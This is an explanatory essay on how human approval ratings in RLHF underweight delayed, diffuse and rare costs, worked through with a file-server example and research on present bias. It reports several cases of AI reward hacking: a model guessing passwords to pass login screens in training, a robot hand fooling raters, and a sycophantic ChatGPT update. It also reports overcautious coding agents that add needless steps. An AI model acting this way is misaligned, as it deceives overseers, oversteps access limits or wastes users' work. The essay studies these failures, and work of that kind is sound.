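# Why immediate human approval underweights delayed, diffuse and low-probability costs

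## How human approval is used to train AI assistants

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models, which are programs that produce text, including computer code, in reply to a request. Companies build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and code. After this stage, it does not yet reliably do what someone asks. During post-training, the company turns it into an assistant, largely by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely.

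People supply part of that score. Soon after the model finishes an answer or a piece of code, someone rates it, gives it a thumbs-up, chooses it over another output, or decides to keep the code. These are all forms of approval at delivery, meaning that the person judges the work on receiving it, before anyone knows its consequences. This is soon enough to catch many faults, such as a program that crashes on its first run and gets a bad rating. Other faults take months to surface, or harm people who never saw the output, and by then the rating has already been used in training.

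### From a choice to a score

Developers usually train assistants on such judgments using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the assistant against that model.

Suppose a user wants a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. The assistant writes two versions. A rater, meaning anyone whose judgment of an output is recorded, sees both and picks the better one. The company stores the request, both versions and the choice, and repeats this for many requests. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), early work on language models had people choose among four outputs at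 a time. Later projects moved to pairs.

People cannot rate every output that the assistant will produce during training, so the company fits a reward model to stand in for them. This is a second model that reads an output and returns a single number, r. A common way to link the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

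P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives version A a score of 2 and version B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. This is the predicted probability that a rater will choose A. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice. Here, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

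Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula, and it summarises how often raters choose one output over the other. If two versions look and work alike today, but one will cost far more to maintain in ways raters cannot see, raters will split about evenly between them. The best-fitting difference in score will then be close to zero, however large the difference in maintenance costs.

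In the last step, the assistant answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to raise its average score. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without this or a similar restraint, the assistant can learn to produce outputs that score well but are not good. This is an example of a Goodhart effect, in which optimising a measure makes it a worse guide to the goal.

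Casper and colleagues write the feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the example shown and ε is random noise. The formula has no term for events after the rating. They also describe a case in which x was missing information. Researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using the judgments of people who watched flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, where they could not tell whether it was reaching for the object or hovering in front of it. Similarly, a rater looking at finished code cannot see what will happen to it later.

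### Who the raters are

Paid annotators rate outputs for tasks that are not their own. Companies hire many of them through outside platforms, typically to compare two answers to a request and choose the better one. Annotators are seldom representative of the public. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 account of its annotators, about half of whom were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half aged 25 to 34. They also note that OpenAI selected annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers.

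Few figures are available on how long annotators spend on each comparison, but the way they are paid suggests pressure to work quickly. Employers often pay by the example, and Casper and colleagues point out that this rewards cutting corners. An annotator who spent an afternoon testing two versions of a function for faults that might appear next year would earn very little. The annotator will also never run the function in a real business, so they won't find out about even a bad mistake and learn from it.

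Users rate the work an assistant does for them, often with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They are not given a set question to answer or a minimum time to spend. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company thought the thumbs data had probably contributed, along with other changes. User approval also helps OpenAI decide whether to release a model. Before release, the company tries a candidate model on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. Those results were favourable for the April update and helped persuade the company to release it despite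 the unease of some expert testers.

Developers also rate an AI's output when they accept or reject the code it suggests, though they often don't think of it as rating. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key press. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they train on those key presses. In their simplified example, a suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 if the developer accepts it and −0.25 if the developer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward used in practice is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. The new model trained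 this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The time scale is easier to establish here than for annotators. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because their method requires data from the version currently in training. Once the model is updated, developers' choices about the previous version no longer fit the calculation. A fault discovered three weeks later comes from a version that has since been replaced many times, and the method in its basic form can't use it. Cursor runs a slower loop for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out longer tasks. It converts users' interactions with the agent into reward signals and produces an updated model about every five hours. That is long enough to capture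 a complaint made the same afternoon, but hardly long enough for a maintenance problem to appear.

Some companies look slightly beyond initial acceptance. GitHub tracks the share of suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant, that developers accept and how much of the accepted text they keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits a new model with 20% more "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Retention is the better measure because developers sometimes change their minds and delete a suggestion soon after accepting it. But they also keep code whose faults they have not noticed.

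### What else goes into training now

Post-training now includes more than RLHF as Casper and colleagues described it in 2023, so human raters play a smaller part than that description alone would suggest. In OpenAI's 2025 account, user approval is one of several criteria behind the reward signals, along with whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (the company's written statement of how its models should behave). OpenAI concluded that the April changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

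Written principles are now also used to train AI assistants. Anthropic explains that in Constitutional AI, its early version of this approach, a model evaluates its own outputs against a set of principles, whereas in ordinary RLHF crowd workers choose between two outputs. Anthropic has since written a much longer constitution for Claude, and its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the values in that constitution as the aim of post-training. According to the system card, crowd workers still help to improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes graders in reinforcement learning that are AI models or fixed rules that a computer can apply.

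OpenAI's recent documents are less specific about ratings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and to follow its written policies. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. The company also used data from outside vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from its own earlier models. These details don't show how many of those interactions served as approval ratings.

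*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, contains the most direct statement on the role of human feedback. It says that post-training now relies on much more than human feedback, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role", and that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much weight human ratings carry against the other signals, so it is hard to be more exact than "central".

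Some of the newer signals still have the problem of timing. An AI grader usually sees the same finished output that a human would. It can be instructed to look for later problems, which is a real advantage, but it has to predict them. Automatic tests also score code at delivery, within seconds or minutes of its arrival. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Nobody's opinion enters during scoring, but the people who wrote the tests decided in advance what would count. For the customer list, the tests might confirm that the function removes duplicates without removing any genuine customers. They will detect that the function becomes unusably slow on a list a hundred times longer only if someone thought to write a test for it, and it is even harder to test whether the next programmer will be able to understand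 the code.

Anthropic reports an example from the training of Mythos 5.1. Some automatically scored computer-use tasks opened on a login screen, but the instructions gave no login details. Attempts scored higher when the model guessed common passwords or found another way past the screen. When Anthropic then tested its production models on login screens in separate tasks, all of them looked for credentials every time. An audit found that about half of the company's computer-use training environments either rewarded similar shortcuts or left them open, and Anthropic removed those environments from later training runs until it could improve them. No human rater had approved the password guessing, and the automatic score measured whether the model completed the task without considering how.

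### Delayed, diffuse and rare severe costs

Three kinds of cost are especially easy to leave out of a judgment at delivery.

A delayed cost arises after the rating. For example, an assistant might write the same date-conversion code in six places in a program where one shared function would have done. The program works and the developer accepts it. A year later, a supplier changes its date format, and a colleague has to find and correct all six copies. Programmers call this technical debt, meaning future work created by choosing the quicker solution now.

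A diffuse cost, which economists call an externality, falls on people other than the rater, often in amounts too small for any one of them to complain about. For example, an assistant might write a script that downloads a large file from a free public server every time it runs, instead of keeping a local copy. The script is short and does its job, but the organisation that runs the server pays for the traffic, and the server's other users wait slightly longer.

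A rare severe cost is a large loss with a small probability. For example, a login page may build its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor types. This works for every ordinary name, so a developer trying the page will see nothing wrong, but an attacker who types a fragment of database code can read or erase the customer records. Although the loss is rare, the flaw is a latent defect, meaning that it is present from delivery but ordinary inspection or testing does not reveal it.

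A single flaw can have costs that are delayed, diffuse and improbable. If it lets someone steal the customer records, the theft comes long after the rating, much of the harm falls on the customers, and the theft could easily never have happened. Distinguishing the three kinds of cost is still useful because they need different remedies. Waiting a year before asking for the rating would expose the six copies of the date code. It would do little about the public server, because nobody asks its owners for a rating. Most developers with a vulnerable login page would also get through the year without an attack and rate the page as highly as before.

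Approval at delivery reflects things such as whether the code runs, whether it does what the user asked and whether the user likes it, but it underweights costs that are delayed, diffuse or unlikely.

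## How a rating at delivery can favour the worse output

A rater who underweights a cost may still choose the better output. The rater will choose the worse one only when the neglected costs are large compared with the difference they can see between the two outputs.

Put every benefit and cost in the same unit, such as dollars. The true value of an output is then:

True value = immediate benefit − delayed cost − cost to others − expected rare loss

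The expected rare loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A rater subtracts the same three costs, but multiplies each by a weight:

Rating = immediate benefit − (w_d × delayed cost) − (w_o × cost to others) − (w_r × expected rare loss)

A weight of 1 means the rater counts the cost in full, and a weight of 0 means the rater ignores it. At delivery, the weights are usually below 1. Economists use a similar weight to describe shoppers. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) surveys studies in which people face a visible price p and a less visible charge τ, such as a sales tax, and act as if the total were p + mτ. The average estimate of m was 0.44, so people acted as if the charge were a little under half its actual size.

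### Two versions of a file server

In this invented example, a developer asks for a function that serves files from a permitted folder to web visitors, and the assistant writes two versions.

Version A adds whatever file name a visitor requests to the folder's address and returns the file it finds there. A visitor can include "../", which means "go up one folder", in the name to leave the permitted folder and read other files on the server, which is called path traversal. Version A also loads each whole file into memory, which slows other people's programs on a shared machine, and its tangled layout will make later changes harder. Version B checks that the final address is inside the folder, and it is tidier and uses less memory, but it rejects a few harmless file names, so it is slightly less useful on the first day.

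Version A's flaw is common in real software. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali and colleagues (2025) searched open-source projects on GitHub for this pattern, ran the suspect programs and attacked them automatically, confirming the flaw in 1,756 projects. Ordinary use rarely reveals it because web browsers usually remove the "../" from an address before sending it, but an attacker can use a program that doesn't. The researchers suspect that this filtering by browsers is one reason developers think such code is secure.

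AI models often write code with similar omissions. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares functions written by people and by AI in three programming languages. The AI's functions had roughly half as many lines, probably because they left out input checks and the handling of errors and unusual cases. A rater could easily mistake these omissions for tidiness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also reports path traversal vulnerabilities in AI-written code, mostly where the code did too little to sanitize external input.

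Version B still carries some risk, because a check can be faulty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, concerns a file server that could expose the wrong files if their path began with the same characters as a permitted folder's. Such a check for "/public" might also let through "/public-old".

The invented weights are 0.2 for the delayed cost, 0 for the cost to others and 0.05 for the rare loss.

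| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate benefit | 100 | 90 |
| Delayed cost | 40 | 10 |
| Cost to others | 20 | 5 |
| Expected rare loss | 1% of 5,000 = 50 | 0.1% of 5,000 = 5 |
| True value | −10 | 70 |
| Rating | 100 − 8 − 0 − 2.5 = 89.5 | 90 − 2 − 0 − 0.25 = 87.75 |

Version A is rated 1.75 higher than Version B, although it is worth 80 less and would leave the world worse off than no function at all. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study training by raters who see only part of what an AI has done. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, they call the amount by which something looks better than it is the overestimation error. This error is 99.5 for Version A and 17.75 for Version B, and the difference of 81.75 is just enough to outweigh the true gap of 80.

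### How low the weights must be

Subtracting Version B's rating from Version A's gives 10 − 30w_d − 15w_o − 45w_r. The 10 is Version A's advantage in immediate benefit, and the other numbers are its extra costs. The rater therefore makes the wrong choice whenever:

30w_d + 15w_o + 45w_r < 10

With the weights in the table, the left side is 6 + 0 + 2.25, or 8.25. Raising w_d from 0.2 to 0.26 brings it to 10.05, and Version B wins. Raising w_r from 0.05 to 0.09 has the same effect. The rater doesn't need to count every cost accurately to choose Version B, or even to improve all three weights.

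Version A's advantage in immediate benefit is only 10 in this example, and a larger one would be harder to overcome. Suppose the rater gives all three costs the same weight, w. The costs total 90 more for Version A, so the rater chooses it whenever its advantage is more than 90w, though it is the better choice only if the advantage is more than 90. With w at Gabaix's average of 0.44, the threshold is 39.6, so the rater would choose correctly in the example but wrongly if the advantage were 40 or 80.

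In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered people's ratings of AI answers. One group of crowdworkers marked the errors, and another rated the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Errors that appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, including harmful content, had no measurable effect on the rating, but there may have been too few of them to detect one.

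That study had no independent measure of how much each error should count. Forecasts provide one, because people eventually learn what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares which features of forecasters' written explanations affected people's ratings and which predicted accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, with more of it predicting a less accurate forecast, but it had almost no weight in the ratings. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

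People don't always neglect later costs this badly. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) reviews three studies of how used-car prices respond to the price of petrol. One suggests that buyers count 76% of future fuel costs, and the other two put the figure closer to 100%. But fuel costs are easy to look up, and the buyer pays them. Someone rating Version A may not know about its flaw, and may not be the person it affects.

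### Unseen, discounted and unborne costs

A rater might give the rare loss a weight of 0.05 because they haven't noticed the flaw, because they know about it but care little about a loss that may be years away, or because they expect the loss to fall on someone else. These causes produce the same rating but need different remedies.

When raters can't see a cost, they need information about it. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had developers compare vulnerable programs with repaired versions, taking the majority view of three developers for each pair. The developers usually couldn't tell the difference, and called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. Counting each tie as half right, Liu and colleagues put their accuracy at 59.7%, against 84.9% when the developers judged whether code was correct. These figures imply that the developers picked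 the secure version in about 23% of pairs and the vulnerable one in only about 3%. People who don't program have even less information. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examines scripts that AI wrote to automate routine tasks for such users, and points out that they have no reason to question a vulnerable script.

*HiLDe* (2025) provides some evidence that information helps. It describes a coding tool that highlights security-related choices in the AI's code and shows the alternatives. Participants wrote significantly safer code with it, even though nobody had told them to put security first, which suggests that they cared about the risk once they could see it. But the highlighting may also have hinted that security mattered. Allcott and Sunstein warn of a similar problem in consumer experiments, where information can persuade people as well as inform them.

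The average weight can also be misleading when costs are unseen. Suppose that one rater in 20 notices Version A's flaw and counts the expected loss in full, while the other 19 miss the flaw. The average w_r is still 0.05. If w_d is 0.2 and w_o is 0 for everyone, the 19 prefer Version A by 4 points and the one who noticed prefers Version B by 41. The reward model learns from their choices, 95% of which favour Version A. That share would be the same if the possible loss were 5 million instead of 5,000.

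A discounted cost is one the rater knows about but gives little weight. The developer may expect to spend a day next spring untangling Version A and still choose it, perhaps because of present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now. Reminding the developer of that work is unlikely to change the choice much. Allcott and Sunstein suggest addressing present bias by offering people a way to commit in advance. A programming team could agree on its standards for maintainable code before it sees either version. Some discounting is reasonable, however, since the program may no longer be in use by spring.

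An unborne cost falls on someone else. The developer may understand that Version A slows other people's programs and have nothing to lose by choosing it. Giving the developer more information, or having them commit to looking after their own future interests, doesn't change that. The usual remedy in economics is to charge people for the harm they cause. If the developer had to pay 20 for choosing Version A and 5 for choosing Version B, w_o would rise to 1, and Version B would score 82.75 and Version A 69.5.

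Training could also give more influence to the people who are harmed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a training objective that sets a minimum level of welfare for each person and gives extra weight to the preferences of anyone the model would otherwise push below it. This works only if the developer knows what those people want, but the owners of the slower programs were never asked to rate anything.

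Asking raters directly about other people may also help. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, about 79% of annotators gave higher average harm scores when asked about harm to others than when asked about harm to themselves. But the annotators didn't have to give up anything to call an image harmful, whereas a developer who acted on the same concern would have to give up some of Version A's immediate benefit.

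The reasons can overlap, especially for paid annotators, who won't use the code or be affected by its faults. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. They could have found the fault by clicking a link but missed it, presumably because checking took effort and they had little to gain from it. Here, paying annotators to check may work better than giving them more instructions.

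### When raters give a risk too much weight

Some weights are above 1. Gabaix cites many experiments in which, on average, people treated a 1% chance roughly like a 6% chance. Most of those experiments concern known risks, whereas raters often don't know that a security hole exists. But a rater who has just read about a break-in at another company might well exaggerate the small risk in Version B.

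Suppose a Version C serves only files that the developer lists by hand. Its immediate benefit is 65, its delayed cost and cost to others are the same as Version B's, and it has no risk of the rare loss. Its true value is 50, compared with 70 for Version B. If w_r is 6 and the other weights stay at 0.2 and 0, Version B's rating falls to 58 and Version C gets the higher rating, 63. More warnings about security would make this error worse.

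AI coding agents can also be too cautious. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) cites a finding that leading models took needless defensive actions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, even when the task ruled those actions out. A typical example is rerunning a test on unchanged code. Runs with needless precautions succeeded as often as other runs, so a training score based only on success does not penalise the time they waste. The excess caution therefore doesn't necessarily come from nervous raters.

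Training against one visible fault can also produce another that is harder to see. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, a forum post, gives the example of code that requests a number from a database and, if the request fails, logs a warning and returns 0. The program keeps running and is more likely to pass its tests, but the code that uses the number receives the same 0 whether the value is really 0 or the request failed. If the number is the price of an item in a shop, the mistake could be very expensive. The post attributes such code to training that penalises crashes and failed tests, but offers no experiment to confirm this.

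### Costs that both outputs share

A cost that is the same for both outputs doesn't affect which one wins. Suppose Version B also lacked a proper check and had the same 1% chance of losing 5,000. Its true value would fall from 70 to 25, but the expected loss of 50 would cancel out of the comparison, whatever the value of w_r. With the other weights unchanged, Version A would win by 4. Telling the rater about the flaw wouldn't change the choice between them, though it might persuade the rater to reject both.

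Lang and colleagues explain that comparing outputs shows which is better but not how good either one is. This is harmless if every output the assistant could produce has the same cost, because the cost then doesn't change which output is best. It is a problem if the assistant could have written a safer version that the rater never saw. Akhoundali and colleagues found that popular chatbots produced the path traversal flaw even when instructed to write secure code, so two answers from one model may easily share it. If they do, the reward model learns nothing about the flaw from the comparison, however carefully the rater examines them.

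When a developer judges only one output, the alternative to accepting it is to do without it. A developer who counted Version A's costs in full would value it at −10 and reject it.

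## Present bias: why people give later costs too little weight

Present bias is one reason a developer might knowingly accept the tangled file server, Version A. Economists describe such choices with a discount function, which gives the weight a person puts on a cost or benefit based on how far in the future it is. Present bias, unlike ordinary impatience, leads people to make plans and then abandon them when the time comes.

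### Three discount functions

In exponential discounting, a cost or benefit t periods away is weighted by δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 per month, a cost next month counts for 90% of its size and a cost in two months for 81%. Each further month reduces the weight by the same 10%, so a person who prefers one date to another keeps that preference as both dates approach.

In hyperbolic discounting, a cost t months away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 0.5, the weight drops by a third over the first month, from 1 to 0.67, but by only about 7% between the twelfth month and the thirteenth. Psychologists first used such curves to describe animals' choices, and later people's.

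The beta-delta model is a simpler approximation. Its weights are 1 for the present, then βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. δ is steady discounting, as before, and β is an extra reduction applied once to everything later than the present. If β is 1, the model is exponential discounting, and if β is below 1, the person is present-biased. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation treats the next. Laibson applied it to conflicts within one person in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), because it keeps the steep early drop of the hyperbolic curve and is almost as easy to calculate with as the exponential one.

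### How a plan reverses

Suppose that fixing a flaw takes 10 hours now, or 12 hours next month, when more code will depend on it. The developer has a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, so all future hours get a weight of 0.7, however distant they are. Today, the 10 hours count in full and the 12 hours count as only 8.4, so the developer puts the fix off.

A month earlier, both dates were in the future, so β applied to both. The 10 hours counted as 7 and the 12 hours as 8.4, so the developer planned the fix for the earlier date. The flaw and the work haven't changed since then. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because moving both dates a month closer changes both weights in the same proportion.

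O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give a similar example. Asked in February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most people are inclined to wait. The consequences depend on whether people foresee this change. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to keep to their present plans, and sophisticated if they know they will be tempted again.

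If the repair keeps growing by 20% a month, a naive developer faces the same comparison every month and puts the repair off each time, expecting to do it the next month. After a year, the repair takes about 89 hours. A sophisticated developer with the same β realises that a delay of one month may turn into two. The work would then take 14.4 hours, which count as 10.08, slightly more than the 10 hours needed today. If there is a final deadline, this developer will never delay by more than a month.

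Choosing quick code brings the benefit first and the cost later. In such cases, foresight can make people worse off, because those who expect to give in tomorrow have less reason to hold out today.

### How strong present bias is

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) measured present bias by asking people to schedule tedious tasks. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week study and analysed the choices of 80. Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in the game Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the tasks again.

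Each time participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks, they did so at five exchange rates. At one rate, every task done in the second week removed half a task from the third, and at another it removed one and a half. Augenblick and colleagues used the responses to estimate how much harder each extra task felt and to separate this from impatience. A random draw decided which choice participants had to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected when people worked but not what they earned.

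On average, participants assigned 26.6 tasks to the second week when planning ahead and 24.1 when that week arrived, a reduction of 9.3%. The estimate of β, a measure of present bias where 1 means none, was 0.888. In a companion experiment with cash, it was between 0.974 and 0.988, which is close to no present bias.

People varied a good deal around the averages. Under the study's cut-off, 56% were present-biased about work, while 29% had the opposite bias and took on more work when it was due than they had planned. A person's bias about money had almost no correlation with their bias about work, so a test with money would be a poor way to find out which developers put off maintenance.

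*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a reward or a workload between two dates. The average β was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort.

Some of that present bias may come from selective reporting, since researchers and journals may favour results that show the expected effect. Imai and colleagues found that less precise estimates tended to show more present bias, a common sign of selective reporting. Two methods of correcting for it gave a β of 0.90 and 0.93 for effort, while a third gave 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. Only nine studies of effort were available, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

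*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), a larger and newer analysis, found stronger effects. It covered 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857) for other rewards. It found no sign of selective reporting in the studies of non-monetary rewards. Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume, so 0.750 probably overstates the bias about work.

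These values imply weaker present bias than the 0.7 in the example of the flaw. With a β of 0.888, the 12 hours next month would count as 10.7, so the developer would do the 10-hour fix today. The developer would put it off only if waiting added less than about 1.3 hours, or 3.3 hours with a β of 0.75. Present bias of the measured size therefore matters most when waiting adds only a little work. It can still cause large losses if a naive developer puts the work off every month, adding a little each time.

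Present bias is also too weak to explain the mistake of the rater in the file-server example, who gave the delayed cost a weight of only 0.2. Even if the rater ignored the cost to others and the rare loss, Version B would win as long as the weight on the delayed cost was above one third. A β of 0.75, or even 0.643, is well above that. Steady discounting would reduce the weight further if the cost were years away, but a rater who gives next year's maintenance a weight of 0.2 has probably not noticed most of it.

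### Why money and effort give different answers

People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. A participant in an experiment can choose a larger, later payment and still buy something today with savings or a credit card. Choices about money may therefore reflect the interest rates people can get outside the laboratory more than how they weigh the present against the future. Effort is harder to borrow or store, so someone who agrees to copy 20 rows of Greek letters today experiences the unpleasantness today.

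The definition of "now" can also affect how much present bias a study finds. *How Soon is Now?*, which reports an experiment with 494 people in Kenya, points out that many researchers added a short delay before the earliest payment so that both payments would be equally inconvenient to collect. This delay may have hidden a preference for truly immediate money. Consistent with this, Imai and colleagues found more present bias in studies that paid people by the end of the session than in those that only promised payment by the end of the day.

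Maintenance takes effort from the developer who does it, so estimates of present bias for effort are more relevant than estimates for money. The estimates for money may be more relevant to a company that pays a contractor to maintain its software.

A program's benefit is usually delayed too, in this narrow sense. A script that saves its user ten minutes every week for a year delivers nearly all of its benefit later, so β applies to the benefit as well as to the maintenance. The immediate part of the choice is often the effort of checking or revising the code. Suppose an hour of revision today would save 70 minutes of work next month. The revision is worthwhile, but a developer with a β of 0.75 counts the 70 minutes as only 52.5 and leaves the code as it is.

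### Other reasons for putting work off

Uncertainty can look like present bias. A participant may take the smaller payment today because the experimenter might not send the later one. Similarly, a developer may leave a flaw alone because the program might soon be scrapped. If there is a 30% chance of that each month, the expected work next month is 8.4 hours rather than 12, and waiting is sensible.

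The two explanations make different predictions about plans. A month earlier, the 10-hour repair carries one month's risk of cancellation, so it amounts to an expected 7 hours of work. The 12-hour repair carries two months' risk and amounts to an expected 5.9 hours. If the risk of cancellation were the reason for waiting, the developer would have planned to wait from the start. A steady risk can therefore explain why someone never intends to fix a flaw, but not why someone schedules the repair and then postpones it.

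Uncertainty can also hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain as well as immediate. In many experiments, researchers carry out only one choice, picked at random. This makes the consequence of each choice uncertain, so these experiments may underestimate present bias.

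Transaction costs are the trouble of collecting a payment or getting started on a task. Someone may prefer cash today just to avoid another trip to the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring everyone to log in and do at least ten tasks of each kind every week. They also checked whether participants who cut back the day's work were short of time, and found that on average about eight hours remained before the deadline.

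The study's best evidence for present bias comes from the fourth week, when participants could choose whether their advance plan or their later revision would be more likely to count. When this choice was free, 59% favoured the advance plan. In the earlier weeks, this group had a β of 0.835, compared with 0.965 for the others (a lower β means stronger present bias). People who had only been uncertain about their future workload would have wanted to keep their options open. But hardly anyone would pay more than 25 cents for the commitment, which suggests that a software team may accept binding standards only if they take little money or effort to adopt.

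People may also pay too little attention to how long such work took them before, or be too optimistic about next time. Gibson reports experimental results that rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistent plans and are consistent with optimism. The distinction affects the remedy because optimistic developers might change their minds if they saw how long their last five clean-ups took, whereas present-biased developers may already know and still prefer to wait.

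### Users and paid annotators

The experiments above measured choices about money, tedious work and consumption, not ratings of AI outputs. How far their results apply to raters depends on who bears the later cost.

A user who will maintain the code is in much the same position as a participant with Greek letters to copy, because accepting a tangled program saves effort today but adds work later. Present bias can lower the rating this user gives to a tidier version, especially if that version takes longer to read or needs another round of requests. Present bias about maintenance is less relevant to a user who will hand the program to a colleague, because the colleague will do the work.

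A paid annotator will not have to do the user's later maintenance. In the beta-delta model, β multiplies the later costs that a person will bear, and the annotator's maintenance cost is zero whatever β is. Removing annotators' present bias would therefore not make them count the user's maintenance, which they may not see and will not bear.

An annotator who will never run the code might even judge its later costs more evenly than the user would, because all its consequences are equally remote for the annotator. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a present-biased person chooses consistently when neither the costs nor the rewards are immediate. This is only a conjecture, since most research on present bias concerns people's own rewards and work, and much less is known about how people weigh sooner against later when choosing for someone else.

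Present bias can affect how carefully annotators work. Checking takes effort now, but annotators benefit from a reputation for accuracy only later, so a present-biased annotator may check less and miss more faults. A bonus paid soon after an annotator finds a fault would address this more directly than a promise of better assignments next year.

Researchers could test the difference between users and annotators by adapting the experiment with the Greek letters. They could ask users to choose between a quick version and a maintainable one a month before delivery, and again at delivery, describing the later work the same way both times to keep information equal. Present bias predicts that some users will switch to the quick version at delivery, but that annotators judging the same pair for someone else will not. If both groups chose the quick version on both occasions, something other than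 present bias would have to explain their choices.

### Inferring what people want from inconsistent choices

Training on approval treats a choice as evidence of what someone prefers. A developer who plans to fix a flaw, but decides to leave it when the day comes, has given evidence of both preferences. If an AI company records only the later decision, it will conclude that the developer doesn't mind the flaw.

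*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a way to infer people's preferences from their choices that allows for preference reversals. The method starts with many hypothetical people, who differ in what they like, how strongly they discount the future, how randomly they act and whether they are naive or sophisticated. It then calculates how likely each one would be to make the choices actually observed, and gives more weight to those more likely to make them.

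In one example, a simulated person walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who only wanted doughnuts could have gone to another branch nearer the starting point, so the route suggests that this person set out for the café and gave in to temptation. In another example, the simulated person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once, and the method gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café overall. Under a model that assumes consistent preferences, the same choices imply that the person prefers doughnuts and that the visit to the café was random.

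A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than chance, but it shows how much a bias can change what the same choices imply about preferences. The route to the doughnut shop also provided evidence, whereas a thumbs-up doesn't show the steps that led to it. A coding tool might do better if it also considered a developer's earlier request for maintainable code, or a clean-up task the developer had scheduled and postponed three times.

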